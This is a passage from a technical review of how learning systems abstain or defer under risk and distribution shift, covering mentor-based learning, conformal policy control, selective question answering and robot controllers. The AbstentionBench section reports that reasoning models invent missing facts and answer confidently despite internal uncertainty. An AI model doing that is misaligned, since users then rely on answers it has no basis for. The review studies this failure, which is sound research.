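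The limit itself applies to average damage. Suppose it allows one unit per shift. One robot scuffs a wall every shift, which counts as one unit. Another crushes a worker in one shift out of 10,000, which the designers count as 10,000 units, and does no damage in the rest. Both robots average one unit per shift, so both meet the limit exactly.

Averaging over time hides catastrophes in the same way. A 0.1% chance of catastrophe per step becomes a 63% chance over 1,000 steps. Catastrophe can still be likely even if the average shrinks towards zero as runs get longer. For example, if the chance per step is $1/\sqrt{T}$ in a run of $T$ steps, it is 1% for a run of 10,000 steps and 0.1% for a run of a million, but catastrophe is practically certain in both.

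Finally, some limits are impossible to meet. A car already sliding on ice may have no action with an acceptable expected harm. Methods guaranteed to respect a limit from the first step therefore often assume that the agent already knows a safe policy. Liaw and Plaut (2026) note in *Learning When Not to Learn* that such methods generally also assume that the safe policy meets the limit by a known margin and that the harm in a single step is bounded.

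These assumptions let the agent explore at a fixed rate. Suppose the limit is an average harm of 0.01 per step, the safe policy averages 0.004, and no action can cause more than 1. The agent can then try unknown actions on about 0.6% of steps and stay within the limit even if every one of them causes the maximum harm. But this rate allows a worst-case outcome about once every 166 steps. If harm had no upper bound, no exploration rate above zero would be safe.

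### Learners that know what they know

A learner can avoid guessing if it recognizes which answers its data already determine. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) formalizes this idea. An unknown function from a known class $H$ gives the correct outputs, and an adversary may choose the inputs. For each input, the learner must either predict the output accurately or answer "I don't know" and then observe the output. A run fails if any prediction is inaccurate, and the probability of failure must stay below a set level. The number of "I don't know" answers must also stay within a fixed bound.

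The model's guarantees do not depend on how often each input occurs, so they still hold when the learner's own actions determine which inputs it receives next. Li and colleagues designed the model this way with acting agents in mind.

If $H$ is finite and the outputs are noiseless, the learner can keep track of every function that fits the data so far and predict only when they all agree. Rejectron uses a similar test of disagreement. Each "I don't know" eliminates at least one function, so there are at most $|H| - 1$ of them. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one regular starts fights and another prevents them. With ten regulars, there are 1,024 possible groups of drinkers but only 90 ways to assign the two roles, so the learner says "I don't know" at most 89 times before it can predict every fight.

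In their main application, however, "I don't know" was a reason to explore. An agent looking for the lowest-cost route through a network would try the links whose cost it couldn't yet work out. This makes sense if the worst outcome is a high-cost journey, but an agent near a staircase should treat "I don't know" as a reason to hold back, because the damage from a fall may be irreversible.

Forbidding all mistakes can also make easy problems very hard. Suppose exactly one 20-bit string is positive. A learner that is allowed no mistakes might have to answer "I don't know" to 1,048,575 strings. A learner that is allowed one mistake can answer "negative" every time until it makes that mistake, which reveals the positive string.

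Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, worked out this tradeoff for any finite class. With $k$ mistakes allowed, their algorithm needs at most

$$(k+1)\,|H|^{1/(k+1)}$$

"I don't know" answers. For a million functions, the bound falls from 999,999 with no mistakes to 2,000 with one and 300 with two.

With one mistake allowed, the algorithm compares the remaining functions' predictions on each input. If fewer than 1,000 functions are in the minority, it predicts the majority label. If that prediction is wrong, fewer than 1,000 functions remain, and the algorithm can finish without another mistake. Otherwise, it answers "I don't know", and the true label then eliminates at least 1,000 functions, which can happen at most 1,000 times. Sayedi and colleagues relate this to the well-known puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg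 survives a fall, where each permitted mistake corresponds to an extra egg.

An agent can make this trade only if it survives its first mistake. *Knows What It Knows* is the opposite extreme, which *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes as assigning an infinite loss to errors.

### Asking a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace the infinite penalty with a probability. They define $\mu_t$ as the chance that the agent's action at step $t$ avoids catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximize the product $\mu_1 \mu_2 \cdots \mu_T$, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe over all $T$ steps. It never observes these probabilities, and its only source of information is a mentor who shows, on request, what they would do.

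They first show that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, an agent that asks the mentor for help on a vanishing fraction of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the inputs into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't reveal the safe action in any other.

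Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the wrong action carries an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000. An agent that asks 1,000 times has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, so it makes about 450,000 wrong choices. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is then only about 0.001%.

The positive result needs two assumptions. The mentor's policy must come from a known class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, and similar inputs must call for similar actions. The second assumption means that if the agent copies what the mentor did on an input at distance $z$ from the current one, the risk differs from that of the mentor's action on the current input by at most $Lz$, for some constant $L$. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm probably carry similar risks. If they don't, the two cases differ in some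 way that a better set of features would capture.

The algorithm runs an ordinary learner that imitates the mentor and occasionally asks the mentor for help at random. Before taking the learner's proposed action, the agent looks for the nearest earlier input on which the mentor chose that action. If this input is more than $\varepsilon$ away, the agent asks for help. The learner keeps the number of mistakes low, and the distance check limits the extra risk of each one to $L\varepsilon$. With a suitable $\varepsilon$, the total extra risk compared with the mentor goes to zero as the run gets longer, and so does the fraction of steps on which the agent asks for help.

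The 2025 paper extends this to Markov decision processes in which the agent must also earn reward and can never return to the start. It compares the agent with a mentor who begins in the same state and follows their own path. Some earlier work instead compared the two along the agent's path. Under that comparison, an agent that had fallen into Hell would be scored as perfect, because no action there would do better.

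The fraction of steps on which the agent asks a question may fall very slowly. The bound on the number of questions grows like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $n$ is the number of input features. Ignoring constants, the bound for a million steps is 100,000 questions with two features and about 530,000 with ten. The theorem also assumes that the mentor answers every question before the agent has to act, which would be demanding for a human supervisor.

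Whether a mistake is irreversible can also depend on who is available to fix it. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot arm that pushes an object off a table and can't retrieve it without a person's help. The paper's agent learns to recognize and avoid such states, and asks for help if it enters one anyway. In simulated control tasks, it learned with fewer human interventions than existing methods.

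### Learning without a mentor

Liaw and Plaut model an agent that cannot ask for help as a bandit problem, in which actions earn rewards but don't influence later inputs. For each input $x$, the agent either abstains, which always earns 0, or commits to a policy it learned earlier. The reward for committing is at most 1 but has no lower limit, and it changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. The origin represents the most familiar input, where committing is known to earn a positive reward, and an input's distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar it is.

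An agent that abstains does not learn what reward it would have received by committing. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (2021) studies the reverse setting, where the learner gets feedback by abstaining.

Regret is the reward an agent loses by not making the best choice on every input. Liaw and Plaut prove that trying each action once, as many bandit algorithms do, can lead to infinite expected regret. This happens if the reward keeps falling as inputs get farther from the origin and their average distance from the origin is infinite.

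Caution doesn't always solve the problem either. Suppose that $L = 1$ and 1,000 inputs all lie at a distance of 1,000. Committing always gives a reward of 1 in a good world and always loses 999 in a bad one. The agent can tell the worlds apart only by committing, which loses 999 in the bad world, but never committing gives up a total of 1,000 in the good one. When the distance grows with the number of inputs like this, no algorithm can make the average regret go to zero in both worlds.

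Their algorithm handles cases between these extremes. It draws a ball of radius $\ln T$ around the origin and always abstains outside it. It divides the inside into small cubes and commits in each one until the results show with high confidence that committing there is harmful. For a million inputs the radius is 13.8, so with $L = 1$ a single commitment loses at most about 14. If the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the expected regret is at most of order

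$$(L + \sigma^2)\, T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}} (\ln T)^{n+1} + T \cdot P\big(\|x\| \ge \ln T\big),$$

where $\sigma$ measures the noise in the rewards. The first term is the cost of learning inside the ball. The second is the reward lost by abstaining outside it, at most 1 per input. If the chance of an input beyond distance $r$ is $e^{-r}$, only about one input in a million falls outside the ball. If it is $1/r$, about 72,000 do. In that case the second term grows almost as fast as $T$ and eventually dominates the bound. A larger ball would reduce it but would expose the agent to larger single losses.

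The learning term is also large. With one feature and ignoring constants, it is better than never acting only after about 24 million inputs.

The radius also depends on $T$, so an agent with a longer run accepts larger single losses. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that any loss in their model stops being catastrophic if the run is long enough. That may be reasonable for money but not for a fatal crash, which is just as serious however many more journeys the car makes.

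### Stopping partway through a task

*Learning When to Stop* extends Rejectron to settings where abstaining interrupts a task, such as a car stopping halfway through a journey. In a bandit problem, by contrast, an agent that abstains on one input moves on to the next. The learner has recordings of an expert's states and actions in a training environment. It has only the states that the same expert visited in the new environment, like dashcam footage that shows where a car went but not how the driver steered. The new environment can respond to actions in arbitrarily different ways from the training environment.

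The learner must rarely stop in the training environment, and in the new one it must perform nearly as well as the expert until it stops. The algorithm, SeqRejectron, runs one policy that matches all the recorded actions and compares it with several others that also match them, called validators. It stops as soon as any validator would act differently. The unlabelled recordings help it choose a small set of validators that usually differ from the policy in time. Applying Rejectron separately at every step would need data that grows with the square of the number of steps, which SeqRejectron avoids by checking whole journeys.

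The guarantee still takes a lot of data. With a million candidate policies, it takes about 1.8 million labelled journeys, and as many unlabelled ones, to limit both the stopping rate and the extra cost (as a fraction of the highest possible cost) to 10% with 90% confidence. The experiments used 30 labelled demonstrations and an approximate version of the algorithm, so they test the idea more than the theorem. The expert took over whenever the algorithm stopped, and the table shows how far this closed the performance gap between a policy that never stops and the expert.

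| Task | Change in the new environment | Gap recovered | Stopped in training environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% heavier | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber | Harder game mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | Harder game mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | Harder game mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| Two-legged walker | Motor torque cut to 40% | 51% | 1.6% |

Choosing the validators carefully is central to the proof, but it made a clear difference only on the pendulum task. At a 5% stopping rate, random validators left 27% of the gap there, while the chosen ones left 0.2%. On the other tasks, random validators did about as well as chosen ones. Training the validators to disagree with the main policy on the new states mattered more, raising the share of the gap recovered on the walker task from 16% to 51%.

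The method relies on the shift leading to unfamiliar states. When the walker received a single shove at the start, its later states resembled those in training, and stopping recovered nothing. As with Rejectron, a large shift may make the agent stop nearly every time.

### Staying close to a safe policy

An agent can also abstain by degrees, acting more like a policy it knows to be safe when a new one looks too risky. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, maximize expected reward while keeping the expected loss in each round below a limit $\alpha$. They start with a safe policy and a new policy trained for reward, and limit how much more likely the new policy can make any action:

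$$\pi_\beta(a|x) \ \propto \ \min\big(\pi_{\text{new}}(a|x),\ \beta\, \pi_{\text{safe}}(a|x)\big).$$

A very small $\beta$ gives back the safe policy, and a very large one gives the new policy. Here is an example with three actions:

| Action | Safe policy | New policy | Combined, $\beta = 2$ | Chance of violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 50% | 0% |
| B | 9% | 30% | 45% | 10% |
| C | 1% | 50% | 5% | 60% |
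| Overall risk | 1.5% | 33% | 7.5% | |

With a 10% limit, $\beta = 2$ is acceptable, but $\beta = 5$ would raise the risk to 10.9%.

The agent doesn't know the last column, so it has to estimate the risk from the safe policy's record. It weights each past action by how much more likely the combined policy is to choose it. Unknown weights were the main obstacle to certifying error rates after a shift, but here the agent causes the shift itself and can calculate them from its own policies. It adds an allowance for the worst possible outcome in the next case, raises $\beta$ step by step from the safest value, and keeps the last value before the estimated risk exceeds the limit. Prinster and colleagues prove that

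$$\text{expected loss} \ \le \ \alpha + \max(\alpha, B - \alpha)\, \epsilon,$$

where $B$ is the largest possible loss and $\epsilon$ is the average relative change in $\beta$ when one calibration case replaces another. With $\alpha = 10\%$, $B = 1$ and $\epsilon = 2\%$, the bound is 11.8%.

The theorem assumes exact weights, which take too much computation over many rounds, so the experiments used approximations. On three regression datasets, the method kept violations at the 20% target while choosing which training examples to collect. In another test, a small language model proposed sequences in a simplified version of molecular design. Without control, over 80% of its proposals soon broke the design rules. With violation limits somewhat above 60%, the method found slightly better sequences than the uncontrolled model, probably because it wasted fewer trials. Breaking a rule in these tests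 wastes one trial, so the results show that the method can control frequent, minor failures. They are weaker evidence about rare disasters, especially since the guarantee again holds only on average over situations and calibration samples.

### A reward for abstaining

Conformal policy control assumes that the world responds to each action as it did before. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives a result for when this assumption fails. They use past records to learn a policy that chooses between two treatments for each patient. If the policy abstains, it receives the average outcome of the two treatments plus a small bonus $p$.

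Their algorithm uses half of the data to find all the policies that perform almost as well as the best one. It builds candidates that abstain wherever one of these policies disagrees with the best, then uses the other half to pick a candidate. With the bonus, the loss compared with the best policy that never abstains shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ patients, up to a logarithmic factor, rather than the usual $1/\sqrt{n}$. The proof assumes that the records include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome, and that every kind of patient had some chance of receiving either treatment.

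The bonus can also be interpreted as protection against concept shift. Suppose the treatments have average outcomes of 0.62 and 0.58 in the records, on a scale from 0 to 1, but outcomes may since have changed by up to 0.1 in total. A policy that always picks the better treatment could get as little as 0.52. One that tosses a coin gets at least 0.55, because a change to either treatment affects only half the patients. In general, if the possible change is $\delta$, maximizing the worst-case outcome is the same as maximizing the ordinary objective with a bonus of $p = \delta/2$. The policy should abstain when the treatments differ by less than $\delta$.

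A hospital would have to choose $\delta$ without seeing the new outcomes, and abstaining here means choosing a treatment at random, which few doctors would consider a safe default. Sawarni and colleagues' simulations tested a different use, in which the policy follows an existing treatment rule when it abstains. The system adopts the new policy only if a statistical test on separate data shows an improvement. Over more than 2,000 runs, it adopted a worse policy at most 5% of the time, as intended. With 1,000 or more patients, it found improvements more often than the alternatives, but with 500 or fewer, a simpler method without abstention did better.

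### Recovering instead of abstaining

Lin and Lee (2025) argue in *Monitor and Recover* that detecting a shift and then abstaining is often the wrong approach for machines that act in the physical world. Many shifts are harmless, so a detector will often stop a system that would have worked. Needless alarms can also be dangerous, as when hospital monitors sound so often that staff develop alarm fatigue and stop responding properly. And if no person is there to take over, abstaining means that nobody acts.

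One approach is to monitor for danger directly and correct the input where possible. One such monitor predicts a vehicle's path and estimates how close it will come to breaking a safety rule, with a margin for error that adapts to recent mistakes. In simulations, it caught most violations in time, even after a distribution shift. Another system applies a series of corrections, such as removing noise, to make an image look more like the training data. This restored part of the accuracy lost to bad weather and image corruption.

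The criticism applies to systems that halt whenever something looks new. But a selector can use predicted harm instead of novelty, as Chow's rule does, and a system that abstains can still act. Conformal policy control falls back on a working policy, and SeqRejectron hands over to an expert. Lin and Lee's proposals also need a fallback. Predicting a collision doesn't provide a way to avoid it, and partial recovery leaves some images that the system will still interpret incorrectly. Their monitor also relies on adaptive conformal prediction, which limits the fraction of misses over a long run, so it could still miss a critical violation.

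### When stopping is unsafe

These results all depend on a fallback that is safe when the agent needs it. Liaw and Plaut assume one by giving abstention a reward of 0 in every case. *Learning When to Stop* reports an unsafe fallback in one version of Space Invaders, where handing over to the expert late in the game did worse than never handing over.

Suppose an automated car approaches a tunnel in heavy spray. The tunnel has no hard shoulder, and there is a 10% chance that the car's cameras will become unreliable inside. If they do, the car has a 1 in 200 chance of crashing if it drives on, and a 1 in 100 chance if it stops in the lane, because other cars may hit it from behind. If it waits in a lay-by before the tunnel, the chance of a crash is 1 in 100,000.

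| Plan | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| Wait in the lay-by | 0.001% |
| Enter, and drive on if the cameras fail | 0.05% |
| Enter, and stop if the cameras fail | 0.1% |

A system designed as if stopping were always safe would choose the last plan, entering the tunnel while its cameras worked and stopping in the lane if they failed. A constrained Markov decision process can distinguish safe stops from dangerous ones because its cost function can depend on where the car is. With these numbers, the car should abstain before the tunnel, while its cameras still work, but keep driving if they fail inside.

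## Experiments on whether rejection still works after a shift

In the standard experiment on rejection, researchers keep a trained model and its risk score fixed and compare the risk-coverage curves on familiar and shifted data. In a fuller version, they also apply the old threshold to the shifted data and measure the resulting coverage and selective risk.

### Ranking failures and threshold failures

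Suppose a tumour detector answers when its confidence is at least 0.8. At its old hospital it answers 80 of every 100 patches and gets 4 of them wrong, a selective risk of 5%. At a new hospital it would get 30 of every 100 patches wrong if it answered them all. Here are two things that could happen there:

| | Ranking still works | Ranking has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers at the old threshold | 22 of 90 (24%) | 27 of 90 (30%) |
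| Wrong answers among the 60 most confident | 3 of 60 (5%) | 18 of 60 (30%) |

The old threshold breaks a 5% cap whether or not the confidence ranking still works. If the ranking still works, a higher threshold solves the problem, and the hospital only needs enough labelled patches to find it. If the ranking has failed, rejecting the least confident patches is no better than rejecting patches at random, so the hospital needs a better score or a better model.

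A threshold failure can turn into a ranking failure when a system receives data from several sources. Suppose confidence ranks patches correctly within each of two hospitals, but predictions made with 90% confidence are 95% accurate at one and 70% accurate at the other. A separate threshold for each hospital would work well. A system that can't tell the hospitals apart has to use one threshold, so it will accept many of the second hospital's errors ahead of correct answers from the first hospital that have lower confidence.

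### Question answering across domains

In an early language experiment, *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) tested rejection on a mixture of familiar and shifted data. The paper trained BERT, a small language model by current standards, to answer SQuAD's questions about Wikipedia. Half of the test questions came from SQuAD and half from one of five other datasets, such as news or trivia. The model's confidence separated right from wrong answers well on SQuAD, but the model was overconfident on the other questions and answered too many of them.

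A separate model was then trained to predict whether each answer was right, using only the lengths of the passage and answer and the five highest probabilities. Some versions were also trained on examples from a dataset other than SQuAD or the new test data. The table gives the share of questions each method could answer at two levels of accuracy, averaged over 20 combinations of datasets.

| Method | Answered at 80% accuracy | Answered at 90% accuracy |
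|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Confidence, with BERT also trained on the third dataset | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Error predictor trained on SQuAD | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Error predictor trained on SQuAD and the third dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking of the original model's answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The extra data helped more when it was used to train the system to predict its errors than when it was used to train BERT to answer questions. Even the best error predictor left most of the gap to a perfect ranking open, especially at 90% accuracy. These figures also assume the best threshold for the test data, and a deployed system would have to find that threshold.

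More recent language models have trouble with a similar shift. In the SQuAD-to-NewsQA test described earlier, Liu and colleagues estimated that neither of their models could meet the coverage floor, even when allowed an error rate of up to 20%.

### The gap to an ideal selector

An ideal selector would accept all of a model's right answers before any wrong one. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, study how far real selectors fall short of this. If a model gets a fraction $a$ of all inputs right, the ideal selector has 100% accuracy until it runs out of right answers, and $a/c$ at any higher coverage $c$. The selective-classification gap is

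$$\Delta(c) = \min(1,\ a/c) - \text{selective accuracy at coverage } c.$$

The model in the earlier ten-patch example gets 70% of patches right. At 50% coverage, four of its five answers are right, whereas a perfect ranking would make all five right, so the gap is 20 points. At full coverage the gap is zero for any model, because the model answers every patch regardless of rank. A shift can therefore greatly reduce a model's accuracy without widening the gap, as long as the new errors are ranked last.

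Rabanser and Papernot bound the measured gap by a sum of five terms:

$$\widehat{\Delta}(c) \le \varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}} + \varepsilon_{\text{approx}} + \varepsilon_{\text{rank}} + \varepsilon_{\text{stat}} + \varepsilon_{\text{misc}}.$$

- $\varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}}$ is the error rate that even the best possible classifier would have on the accepted inputs, because their labels are uncertain.
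- $\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}$ is meant to capture how far the trained classifier falls short of the best possible one on those inputs.
- $\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}$ is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs. It compares them with an equal number of inputs on which this classifier is most likely to be right.
- $\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}$ allows for the finite test set and shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.
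- $\varepsilon_{\text{misc}}$ covers practical problems, mainly incomplete training and distribution shift.

The published definition of $\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}$ mistakenly compares the chance that the classifier is right with the chance that the label is positive, so answering "normal" for a patch that is certainly normal counts as the largest possible error. The bound can also fail. If every patch has a 30% chance of containing tumour and the classifier always answers "tumour", the gap at 20% coverage is 70 points, but the noise, approximation and ranking terms add up to only 30.

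Comparing the classifier with the best possible one makes the bound valid but loose, because noise and approximation error then add up to the whole selective risk, which is always at least as large as the gap. The five terms are therefore more useful as a list of what causes the gap than as a breakdown of its size.

The experiments are better evidence because they vary one cause at a time. Noisier labels and simpler models both widened the gap. In a test with Gemma 3, a family of open-weight language models from Google, the area of the gap on multiple-choice exam questions was 0.107 for a model with 4 billion parameters and 0.082 for one with 12 billion. For the smaller model, the area was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of questions and 0.316 on the noisiest.

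Rabanser and Papernot studied shift with two moons, a toy dataset of two interleaved crescents of points, one for each class. They sheared the test points, rotated them by 30 degrees or moved them in a straight line, without changing their labels. They also tested photographs with 15 kinds of digital corruption and patches from the unseen hospital in Camelyon17. Under shift, the selectors accepted confident mistakes and the gap widened in all three settings, more so when the shift was more severe.

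Moving the points in the two-moons test carries part of one crescent across the other's old position, which changes the correct label there. The test is therefore not pure covariate shift, although the paper describes it that way. No score based only on a point's position and the old data could detect the resulting errors. This makes Camelyon17 a better test of whether selectors can handle new images whose correct labels follow the same rule.

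### Why better calibration may not improve the ranking

Temperature scaling, a common calibration method, divides all of a network's logits by a constant $T$ before converting them into probabilities. Developers choose $T$ to make confidence match accuracy on held-out data. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, without any shift, temperature scaling improved calibration but left the gap largely unchanged. An ensemble of five networks reduced the gap the most, because averaging their probabilities changes the order of the inputs.

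With two classes, temperature scaling raises or lowers every confidence but keeps them in the same order, so it can't change the risk-coverage curve or the gap. It can still make a threshold easier to choose for data that resembles the calibration data.

With three or more classes, changing the temperature $T$ can change how inputs rank by confidence. Suppose there are three classes, and input A's top logit exceeds both other classes' logits by 1, while input B's exceeds one by 0.1 and the other by 3. At $T = 1$, the model is more confident about A (57.6% versus 51.2%). At $T = 3$, it is more confident about B (42.8% versus 41.1%).

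Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are rare because two inputs change places only at isolated temperatures. But the inputs can stay in their new order at every temperature beyond that point, so a large change in $T$ could reorder many pairs. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* proves that as $T$ approaches zero, ranking by confidence becomes the same as ranking by the margin between the top two logits. The margin can be a much better score, as the next results show. So the evidence against temperature scaling applies to temperatures chosen for calibration, and a different temperature might improve the ranking.

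Rabanser and Papernot also check for ranking errors by training a small network to predict from the model's internal features whether each answer is wrong. If it predicts errors better than the model's own confidence does, a better ranking is possible. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, the network showed little room for improvement. On CIFAR-100, it detected errors that both ordinary and temperature-scaled confidence had missed, but hardly any that the ensemble had missed.

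Correcting for label shift can change the order in which inputs are rejected, even with two classes, but the new order isn't always better. *A General Framework for Abstention Under Label Shift* (2018) simulated a label shift in grading diabetic eye disease. Without rejection, the correction raised weighted kappa from 0.73 to 0.78. With 30% of images rejected, it raised kappa from 0.82 to 0.86 under one rejection rule but lowered it from 0.846 to 0.840 under another.

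### Scores for mixed shifts

*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* compared ten scores on test sets that mix ordinary and shifted inputs. The main experiment used EVA, which has 88.8% accuracy on ImageNet. Some test sets added digitally corrupted images, and others added photographs of things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, for which any class the model predicts is wrong. Each table cell lists the average selective risk at coverages up to 10%, then the average over all coverages.

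| Score | ImageNet only | With corrupted images | With unknown classes | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 0.2% / 2.4% | 0.2% / 4.8% | 1.0% / 11.7% | 0.3% / 5.4% |
| Confidence | 3.2% / 3.4% | 4.5% / 5.9% | 13.1% / 12.6% | 5.2% / 6.6% |
| Nearest neighbours | 1.0% / 4.6% | 1.2% / 6.8% | 1.2% / 10.8% | 1.2% / 7.2% |
| Energy | 8.1% / 6.9% | 12.8% / 11.1% | 27.3% / 18.1% | 14.1% / 11.8% |

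The nearest-neighbour score measures an input's distance to familiar examples, and the energy score combines all the logits into one number. Researchers designed both to detect unfamiliar inputs. Energy does badly even on ordinary ImageNet photographs, none of which are unfamiliar.

The margin's advantage is largest among the most confident answers, which matter most when errors do serious harm. When the data included unknown classes, about a third of all answers were wrong, and with most other scores the error rate was almost as high among the few most confident answers. A hospital that raised the threshold in response to such errors could increase its selective risk.

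The margin's advantage doesn't hold for every model. On wildlife photographs from a mix of old and new camera locations, the average risk at coverages up to 10% was 1.8% for the margin and 1.4% for confidence. Over all coverages the two were nearly equal, at 10.0% and 10.1%, while energy again did much worse, at 34.4%. In a toy example with four classes, the margin also lost its advantage at high coverage when the shift was large enough to mix the classes thoroughly.

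Like most work on selective classification, the study tests only the ranking and doesn't examine how to choose a threshold.

### Questions that have no answer

Language models also receive questions that no system could answer from the information given. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. One is how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, with the dog's weight left out. Others rest on a false premise, have no agreed answer or concern events after the model's training. This last group is a form of concept shift, because the correct answer to the same question has changed.

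The benchmark counts how often a model declines, expresses uncertainty or points out what is missing. Another language model classifies the responses, and its labels matched human labels on 88% of a sample. Results ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost no abstention on medical questions with missing details. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters did about equally well.

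Training models to reason step by step made them worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even on mathematics and science. They often invented the missing information, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing uncertainty in their reasoning. Letting them reason longer improved their accuracy but generally reduced abstention further. A carefully written instruction increased abstention, though Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it fixes the underlying problem.

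*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can internally detect that a problem is unsolvable and still fail to abstain. If so, the problem resembles a threshold failure, because the model has the information it needs to abstain but doesn't use it. The paper proposes a method that makes models abstain more often on such problems.

AbstentionBench tested models from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o and o1, so its scores don't describe current models. It also measures one fixed behaviour per model instead of a risk-coverage curve. A model could score well and still be overconfident on answerable questions it gets wrong.

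### Robots that decline to act

Some robot controllers generate several candidate actions and carry out the one that a scoring model rates highest, even if all of them are unsafe. In *BOKBO*, Singh, Happi and colleagues (2026) added an option to abstain. They trained a small network to predict whether an action would use too much force, and calibrated a threshold that should keep unsafe actions to 5% of those executed. In simulated pick-and-place tasks, this reduced the unsafe share from 8.6% to 3.1% at 80% coverage. The success rate rose from 68% to 71%.

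They then kept the threshold and changed the conditions. The table shows results over repeated random splits of the data.

| Condition | Median unsafe share | Splits within the 5% limit | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 2.7% | 86% | 78% |
| Higher temperature setting | 4.1% | 81% | 71% |
| New objects | 3.8% | 78% | 69% |
| Different set of tasks | 4.4% | 79% | 72% |
| More noise than in calibration | 8.7% | 34% | 84% |

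The method worked under three shifts, although Singh and colleagues count four by including the condition without a shift. Under these three, the robot abstained more often and the median stayed below the 5% limit. When the researchers generated candidate actions with more random noise than in calibration, the robot abstained less often even though its actions had become more dangerous. The median rose gradually above the limit, from 5.4% just outside the calibrated range to 11.2% at the highest noise level tested.

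The method's guarantee is weaker than its median results suggest. Even without a shift, 14% of splits exceeded the limit. The calibration step also limits unsafe actions as a share of all decisions, including abstentions. At 78% coverage, a 5% limit on all decisions allows up to 6.4% of executed actions to be unsafe, so the method doesn't strictly guarantee the 5% limit stated in its theorem.

The experiments also showed that two simpler scores, the controller's own confidence and the disagreement among its candidates, failed to rank candidates by safety. Both scores had a correlation of 0.98 with the amount of noise the researchers had added and almost none with safety. When the candidates came from the controller's own randomness instead of added noise, both scores became somewhat informative, though the trained predictor was still better. All of the experiments were run in simulation.

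### Accuracy gaps between groups

Rejection can raise average accuracy while making a system less accurate for some groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that rejection widened existing accuracy gaps between groups on five image and text datasets. In some groups, accuracy fell as the system rejected more.

Rejecting low-confidence predictions can lower accuracy within a group when a model relies on a misleading cue. Suppose a tumour detector has learned that dark stains usually accompany tumours. Among 100 normal patches with dark stains, it labels 40 correctly with low confidence and 60 incorrectly, and it is most confident where the stain is darkest. If a high confidence threshold leaves 5 correct and 30 incorrect predictions, accuracy in this group drops from 40% to 14%. Average accuracy over all patches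 can still improve because such patches are rare.

Jones and colleagues' remedy is to train the model to be about equally accurate in every group before adding rejection. In their tests, rejection then improved accuracy for all groups. Training this way requires knowing the groups, and a shift may bring in groups that nobody labelled.

Another option is to set a separate threshold for each group, if the system can identify the group. Singh and colleagues did this for the robot's ten tasks. With one shared threshold, the 5% limit held in only 71% of splits for handling ketchup, the worst task. With a threshold for each task, the worst figure was 93%, and coverage fell from 80% to 74%. But separate thresholds don't help when the ranking places a group's errors above its correct predictions. They may also reject most cases in the hardest group, leaving the fallback to handle them.

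Rabanser and Papernot recommend reporting the gap for each group and documenting what happens to rejected cases. They also warn that an institution could use uncertainty as an excuse to turn away people it does not want to serve.

### Shifts of increasing severity

Measuring how quickly a method deteriorates requires testing it at more than one level of shift. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets at three levels of severity. The models predict a number, such as the strength of concrete, and give an interval that should contain the true value 95% of the time.

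At the mildest level of shift, training and test data come from a random split. At the next level, they overlap, but the test data are skewed towards one end of a physical variable, such as temperature. At the hardest level, the test data lie outside the training range or come from a new regime. For example, a model trained on concrete up to 28 days old has to predict the strength of older concrete.

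With a random split, intervals from the four methods based on conformal prediction contained the true value at least 94.6% of the time on every dataset. Under the hardest shift, this rate fell to an average of between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always give an interval. The remaining method, a weighted version of conformal prediction, abstained when too few calibration cases resembled the new one, which happened in 85% of cases. It gave intervals for few concrete samples, and only 67% of those intervals contained the true value.

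Under the intermediate shift, the weighted method abstained on 76% of cases in the smallest dataset but almost never in the four largest. It abstained slightly more often with exact weights than with estimated ones, 28% of the time compared with 26%. More accurate weights would therefore not have made it answer more often, but more calibration data probably would have.

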